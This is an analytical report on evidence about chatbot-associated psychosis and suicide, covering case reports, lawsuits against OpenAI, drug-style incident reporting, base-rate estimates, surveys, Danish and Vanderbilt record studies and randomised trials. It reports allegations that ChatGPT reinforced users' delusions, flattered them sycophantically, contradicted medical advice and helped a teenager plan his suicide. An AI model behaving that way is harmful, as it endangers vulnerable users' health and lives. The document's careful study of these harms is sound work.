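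Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" to the popular "AI psychosis", and it is the better term because it doesn't imply that the chatbot caused the psychosis. Other published cases show how varied the association can be.

In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of insomnia, confusion and strange behaviour. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a racing heart and cold symptoms, so doctors also had to investigate a physical illness. The doctors might never have heard about the chatbot if her parents hadn't looked at the phone.

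*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties and attributes his psychosis to substance use. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and to contradict medical advice. Contradicting medical advice could be dangerous even if the chatbot did not help cause the illness.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He improved little after six weeks of medication, became more secretive and began to spend most evenings talking to a chatbot. His heavy chatbot use clearly began after the psychosis did. It may have interfered with his recovery, or he may have talked to the chatbot more because he was still ill.

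Case reports are most useful for helping other doctors know what to ask about. They can't show how common the problem is, partly because doctors tend to write up unusual patients. Researchers have therefore started to search psychiatric records for doctors' mentions of chatbots.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Some of the most detailed accounts come from court filings. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death.

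In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms of use prohibit minors from using the product without a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

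In product liability law, misuse generally protects a manufacturer only if the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. It will be difficult to argue that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen a teenager ignoring the terms of use. The point about his earlier suicidal thoughts is stronger as an argument about causation, but users with such thoughts are also the ones for whom a bad reply is most dangerous. A count of 100 referrals shows little unless one also knows what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time.

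Seven more lawsuits over suicides and delusions followed in California in early November 2025. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safeguards, and they want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and alert emergency contacts. In December, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. The same month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main chatbot companies about at least six deaths to which chatbots had allegedly contributed.

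Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits on 16 October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him over three months into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If this is right, the only group he belonged to that a developer could have recognised as vulnerable was minors. But the account comes from one side, and families often don't know about a teenager's earlier distress.

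The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis. Hill wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, much like the patient described by Pierre and colleagues. Tech Justice Law expects all three suits to join a San Francisco proceeding that coordinates the California cases over ChatGPT.

Two days earlier, eight states had each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their complaints allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving protections such as parental controls and break reminders (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). Outlook India's *Eight US States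 Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that some of the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August.

The states rely mainly on consumer protection law and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how safe ChatGPT is. They could win on that claim without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory would be weaker evidence about causation than a verdict for a family. The states' cases could still force OpenAI to hand over internal documents about its testing.

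Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits and an earlier one from Florida, and that the allegations in the states' complaints hadn't been established in court. Some cases may never produce a finding, because a settlement leaves open whether a chatbot caused the harm. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personalities, agreed to settle several families' suits over harm to teenagers.

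### How cases come to light

For a case to become public, somebody has to suspect that a chatbot was involved, get access to the conversations and be willing to share them. The parents of Aquilina's patient searched her phone. The Human Line Project brings together people who have already concluded that a chatbot harmed them. Lawyers choose cases they think they can win, and reporters choose memorable ones.

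Someone who still believes in the delusion won't contact any of them, and neither will a person who is ashamed, lives alone or has deleted the chats. But once a problem has been in the news, people may blame a chatbot for an illness that would have developed without it.

The number of known cases is almost useless for estimating how common the problem is. The New York Times found nearly 50 crises among ChatGPT users, but its reporters had no way of knowing what share of the total they had found. If it was one in 100, there were about 5,000 crises, and if it was one in 10,000, there were about 500,000.

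The sources also overlap. Some participants in the log study had already appeared in the news, and Mehta and colleagues analysed the same 19 people. Moore and colleagues took the excerpts for DelusionEval from 18 of them. The three papers draw on the same small group of users, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Cases are much better evidence that something can happen. One complete log in which a chatbot dismisses a user's doubts refutes the claim that chatbots never do this and gives developers a conversation to test.

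### Why there was no reporting system

When people wrote to OpenAI's executives in March 2025 about their revelations from ChatGPT, no public body was collecting such reports. Regulators treat a general-purpose chatbot as ordinary software, so it isn't covered by the rules that require makers of medicines and medical devices to report injuries. A doctor could publish a case report in a journal, but that takes months. Each company could see only the complaints it received.

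Drug regulators faced a similar problem around 1960, when thousands of children were born with severe defects after their mothers had taken thalidomide. An individual doctor might see one or two such births, too few to reveal the cause. Britain responded in 1964 with the Yellow Card scheme, which lets doctors, and now patients, report suspected drug reactions to one central body. In the United States, a drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must report it to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, whether or not it thinks the drug was the cause.

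That last condition would be particularly useful for chatbots because a company that has to report only harm it caused can almost always point to another risk factor, as the cases above show. Requiring it to report every serious event it hears of would let someone else look for the pattern.

One common way to find a pattern in reports is to calculate the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a regulator has received 2,000 reports about one version of a chatbot and 10,000 about all other versions, and 100 reports in each group mention delusions. The shares are 5 and 1 per cent, so the ratio is 5. This doesn't mean that the first version is five times as dangerous, because it may have more vulnerable users, or a news story may have prompted more of its users to report. But the ratio would be a good reason to examine that version while people are still using it.

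Reports would have to name the exact model version, because companies can change a model without renaming it. Chatbots are easier to monitor than drugs in one respect, because a developer knows how many people used each version and may still have the conversations. But a chat log can reveal far more than a prescription, and someone who has just recovered from a psychotic episode may not want a regulator to read it.

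*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* proposes a compromise in which companies would voluntarily share anonymised data on harmful events with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure databases. The data would include borderline cases that led to no reported harm, since these could reveal early warning signs. Companies would also voluntarily publish the results of safety experiments, whatever the outcome.

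Existing laws only partly address this problem. California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, requires operators to report annually, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. These referrals are cases where a safeguard worked, so the operator of a chatbot that missed most warning signs would report a reassuringly low number. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents, but they mainly cover catastrophes and loss of control over a model, so one person's delusional spiral would normally fall outside them.

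The European Union's AI Act comes closest to drug safety reporting. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to someone's health, to the European Commission's AI Office. However, an incident counts only if the AI system "directly or indirectly" led to it. The developer must therefore make an initial judgement about causation, usually from a conversation that ends before anyone knows what happened to the user.

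## Surveys, health records and trials

Lawsuits and case reports do not establish whether a chatbot made someone ill or an ill person happened to use one. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, so many people will become psychotic or die by suicide within days of using it, even if it has no effect on anyone. Any effect would raise or lower that number, so a rough estimate of it is useful.

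### Deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

About 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, a page from the World Health Organization. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people, adjusted to a standard mix of ages. If the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025 died by suicide at that rate, the expected number would be:

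800,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 = 71,200 deaths a year, or about 1,370 a week

For the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026, it would be about 2,050 a week.

ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of humanity, however. According to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025), the annual suicide rate ranges from 4.0 per 100,000 in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region to 11.5 in Africa. Applied to 800 million people, those rates give 615 and 1,770 deaths a week. The true figure also depends on users' age, sex and health, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about its users to calculate it.

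A large harmful effect could easily go undetected within this number. Even the worldwide total is uncertain, with another estimate for 2021 at 746,000, give or take about 54,000 (7 per cent). If the expected number among ChatGPT users were uncertain by only 7 per cent, an extra 100 deaths a week would still fall within the margin. That is about 5,000 deaths a year, or roughly one for every 150,000 users.

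Nobody has an actual count to compare with the expected one anyway, because death certificates don't record whether someone used a chatbot.

Even a perfect count of deaths would show only ChatGPT's net effect. Suppose ChatGPT prevents 200 deaths a week by persuading people to seek help, and contributes to 100 others. The total would fall from 1,370 to 1,270, and ChatGPT would look like a public health success even though 100 people a week were dying who would otherwise have lived. If the two effects were equal, the total wouldn't change. A good net effect doesn't excuse the harm if the developer could prevent the bad replies and keep the good ones.

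The calculation gives a strong reason not to treat a user's death alone as evidence against the chatbot, since more than a thousand users would be expected to die in an average week. It does much less to discount a chat log in which the chatbot discourages someone from seeking help. Coincidence doesn't explain what the chatbot wrote, although the log can't prove that the person would otherwise have lived.

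OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if all 1,370 expected deaths occurred in that group, fewer than one in 800 of its members would die that week. Counting users who show these signs is therefore a poor way to count deaths, though the signs are a good reason to offer help.

### Signs of illness and actual illness

The same question arises for OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million, show signs of psychosis or mania. By the usual global estimates, about 0.3 per cent of people have schizophrenia, the best-known psychotic illness, and about 0.5 per cent have bipolar disorder, which involves episodes of mania or a milder form of it. If ChatGPT's users are typical, about 6.4 million of them have one of the two, and OpenAI's figure is less than a tenth of that.

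This doesn't show that people with these illnesses are doing unusually well on ChatGPT, because a diagnosis covers years, including long periods without symptoms, while OpenAI looked for signs in one week's messages. Someone can also be severely ill without showing it in their messages. But a person with neither diagnosis can write something that sounds psychotic because of drugs, lack of sleep or severe depression.

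The comparison settles little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that in a given week 20 per cent of people with schizophrenia have active delusions and 5 per cent of people with bipolar disorder are manic. Together they would make up 0.085 per cent of users. If most of them revealed it in their messages, they could account for all of OpenAI's 0.07 per cent. If only half did, 0.0275 per cent of users, or 220,000 people, would need another explanation, such as other illnesses, false alarms or an effect of ChatGPT itself.

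Many people also become ill for the first time while they are using a chatbot. At 25 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year, a fairly typical estimate, 800 million users would include almost 4,000 new cases a week. The real number could be higher because, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* points out, early symptoms tend to appear in adolescence and early adulthood, when people also use AI most. The New York Times found nearly 50 crises, so few by comparison that they could all be coincidences, and only the details of the conversations suggest otherwise.

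### Who turns to chatbots for support

Surveys can show whether people who are already struggling use chatbots differently, but even their estimates of how many people use chatbots for support vary widely.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of American adults. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* covers another, for the health research organisation KFF, and OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a third, for George Mason University. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) reports a study of people aged 18 to 24, which came out at the end of November 2026.

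Several surveys include minors. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of people aged 12 to 21. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports Pew's figure for teenagers, and *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a survey of pupils by the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation.

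| Source | Respondents in the US | Type of use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Ever, for emotional support | 10% |
| SSRS | 1,343 adults, February–March 2026 | In the past year, for mental health information or advice (any AI tool) | 16% |
| OPEN MINDS | 507 adults, December 2025 | To help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 54% |
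| PhillyVoice | 1,500 people aged 18–24 | Ever, for mental health support | 34% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people aged 12–21, November 2025 | Ever, for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Silberling | Teenagers, report of February 2026 | For emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Chatterjee | More than 5,000 pupils aged 9–17, report of October 2026 | When sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | about 58% |

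Wording probably explains much of the range. Few people would call a request for help with a stressful week "emotional support", but it fits "manage stress". KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a 17-year-old who has a chatbot prioritise her tasks when she is overwhelmed, and a 15-year-old who kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would survive a chemistry test. Both could accurately say they turn to chatbots when stressed, though neither sounds like someone in crisis. Only 12 per cent of pupils in the JED Foundation's survey used AI for friendship and company, according to Dir.bg's *90% от децата използват AI чатботове*, a Bulgarian report on the survey.

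One in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, twice the share among all adults (Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). KJZZ cites a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, although the minimum age for most popular ones is 13.

How often people ask a chatbot for advice is more informative than whether they have ever asked. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 5.8 per cent of the young people who had asked did so daily or almost daily. That is only about 1 per cent of all Americans aged 12 to 21, but almost half a million people. Almost two-thirds of those who had ever asked had told nobody, so parents and doctors would often have no reason to look for a problem.

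In the same survey, 92 per cent of those who had asked for advice found it at least somewhat helpful. McBain and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect sycophancy.

### Distress and heavy use

The surveys are more consistent in showing that people in distress use chatbots more. The JED Foundation found that pupils who turned to AI when distressed had poorer mental health and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. In the study of 18- to 24-year-olds, those who had used chatbots for support were more likely to have clinically significant depression or anxiety.

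Neither result shows that chatbots made anyone worse, because people who already have mental health problems are more likely to ask a chatbot about them. PhillyVoice also reports that young adults who had used chatbots for support were more likely to reach out to friends or family. This too is only a correlation, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that chatbots generally replace friends and family.

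In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 online in July 2025. They used a standard questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis to divide them into groups at elevated and low risk. The two groups were about equally likely to have used AI, but 22 per cent of users at elevated risk used it several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of those at low risk. Users at elevated risk were also more likely to see the chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Depending on the question, between 13 and 31 per cent of the elevated-risk group reported experiences with AI that resembled delusions or could reinforce them.

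The questionnaire put 28 per cent of respondents at elevated risk, far more than will ever develop a psychotic illness, so the result is about people with some unusual and distressing experiences. It still matters for estimates of harm, because if vulnerable people use chatbots about twice as intensively as others, they will also receive more than their share of any bad replies.

Following the same people over time can help show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Maheux told KJZZ that in a forthcoming study, middle school pupils who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier over time, and that a study of young adults had found something similar. She suggests that a chatbot relieves distress in the moment but keeps young people from learning to cope with it. Such studies are better evidence than a single survey, but another cause could still explain both the chatbot use and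 the loneliness. For example, a child who has just lost their best friend may turn to a chatbot and also grow lonelier because of the loss.

### What psychiatric records contain

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard looked for signs of harm in the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched almost 11 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings supplied by ChatGPT. Only 181 notes, from 126 patients, contained any of these terms.

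Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that 38 patients showed signs of possible harm. Delusions were the most common kind (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Smaller numbers had problems such as mania, anxiety or obsessions. Some patients used a chatbot compulsively to calm an obsession or to count calories.

The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as to learn about their illness, talk through problems or feel less lonely. Another 20 got help with practical tasks. So the records contained almost as many possible benefits for mental health as possible harms. However, staff may be less likely to note that a chatbot cheered a patient up than that it confirmed a delusion.

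The 38 patients are 0.07 per cent of the total. OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania is also 0.07 per cent, but the match is a coincidence. The Danish figure covers almost three years, many kinds of harm and only psychiatric patients. It also depends on what staff happened to ask and record. If, for illustration, a quarter of the patients had used a chatbot, the notes would mention it for fewer than one in 100 of those users.

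Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who warned in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, thinks the study found only the "tip of the iceberg", according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. Mentions of chatbots became more frequent over the period, and he attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He also argues enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with a severe illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is a sensible precaution, and doctors often have to advise patients before the evidence is complete. But the study could not show what would have happened to the 38 patients without a chatbot, and advice to avoid chatbots altogether could deprive other patients of something useful.

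In a larger American study from October 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, they identified 28 whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. Another 17 had used AI in ordinary ways, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

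Of the 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened, 17 (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 per cent of the ordinary users and 29 per cent of those with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable early in the illness, which is plausible because someone who has never had a delusion may find it harder to recognise one. But doctors also tend to ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic, so they may simply discover more chatbot use then.

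Bergson and colleagues wrongly say that their prevalence of 0.013 per cent "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07 per cent of users and 0.01 per cent of messages. OpenAI counted signs of illness, whatever part ChatGPT played, while they counted patients whose doctors had recorded, over more than three years, that it played a harmful part. Their paper also describes the 0.013 per cent both as a share of everyone receiving mental health care and as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. The calculation uses all 215,712 patients. If 5 per cent of them had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the share among those patients would be 0.26 per cent, 20 times as high.

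Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, though they don't claim that the model caused them. The release came less than halfway through the study period, and ChatGPT was growing fast. If it averaged four times as many users after the release as before, 84 per cent of cases would fall after the release even if the risk per user had never changed, which is close to the actual share of 86 per cent.

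### Cause, trigger or coincidence

Researchers who disagree about whether chatbots "cause" psychosis may mean different things by the word. A chatbot could make someone psychotic who would otherwise have stayed well, bring on an episode that would have come later, or make an existing episode worse.

The Vanderbilt records mostly fit the last of these. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. These judgements came from doctors' notes, not chat logs, and the categories have no clinical validation. But they suggest that chatbots worsen existing symptoms more often than they trigger psychosis in previously healthy people, at least among patients who reach a hospital.

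Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerability and chatbot traits such as sycophancy produce delusions together, so neither is solely responsible. This fits the experiments with simulated users, where the same chatbots behaved worse with users who had psychosis or mania. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the clinical literature, is more cautious and says the evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

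The caution is justified because neither the Danish nor the American study compared chatbot users with similar patients who didn't use chatbots. A case-control study could ask people in their first psychotic episode how they had used chatbots in the months before their first symptoms, and ask the same of people of the same age and background who had stayed well. Even then, someone on the verge of psychosis may talk to a chatbot all night because they can't sleep, so heavy use could be an early symptom rather than a cause. Dated chat logs would help show which came first, and Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and collect these logs.

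### Randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns participants to groups by chance, whatever their state of mind. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial at MIT and OpenAI for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asking 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The nine groups combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or anything the participant liked). The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

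On average, participants became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, caused these changes.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and with less contact with others, even after the researchers adjusted for where they started. This is the trial's best-known result, but the researchers didn't randomise how long people talked. Participants chose that themselves, so a bad month could have led to both more use and more loneliness.

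The researchers did assign the type of chatbot at random. At equal levels of use, people with a voice chatbot were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage faded with heavy use. Adjusting for use can bias this comparison, because being assigned a voice chatbot also led people to talk for longer.

Other trials have found benefits. In a week-long experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. But the control group's loneliness also fell, possibly because participants experienced the daily check-ins as caring.

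Chatbots built for therapy have reduced symptoms of mental illness. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial in 2025 in which 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder got either a chatbot called Therabot or a place on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved significantly more in the Therabot group. A waiting list is a weak comparison because any attention may do some good, but the result is still good evidence that a chatbot can help people who are unwell. It can't be applied to ChatGPT, which OpenAI designed as a general assistant. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations for safety, and ChatGPT talks to far too many people for that.

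### Why these trials can't detect rare harm

If 0.07 per cent of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, the expected number among Fang and colleagues' 981 participants is 0.7. By the rule of three, a severe harm that affected none of the 981 could still affect up to 0.3 per cent of people, or 2.4 million of 800 million users. In the Therabot trial, only about half of the 210 participants used the chatbot, so the limit for a harm that affected none of those users would be about 3 per cent.

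Suicides are rarer still. At the worldwide rate, the expected number among 981 people in four weeks is 0.007, so researchers would have to repeat the trial about 150 times to expect one suicide, whether or not the chatbot contributed to it.

Trial participants also tend to be at lower risk than the people in the case reports. Researchers often exclude people who are suicidal or psychotic, for good ethical reasons, and someone in a manic episode is unlikely to fill in questionnaires for a month. Fang and colleagues' participants were 40 years old on average. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, they came from an online recruitment service and received $100 each. They used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The chat logs Moore's team studied included conversations of up to 5,067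 messages.

A small trial could still answer the narrower question of whether heavy use contributes to poor sleep, loneliness and less contact with friends. Researchers could recruit people who already talk to a chatbot for hours every day, help a randomly chosen half to cut down, and compare the two groups. These problems are common enough for a few hundred participants to be informative. Such a trial would also be much easier to defend ethically than one that exposed vulnerable people to a sycophantic chatbot, because it would reduce a risk that participants had already chosen to take.
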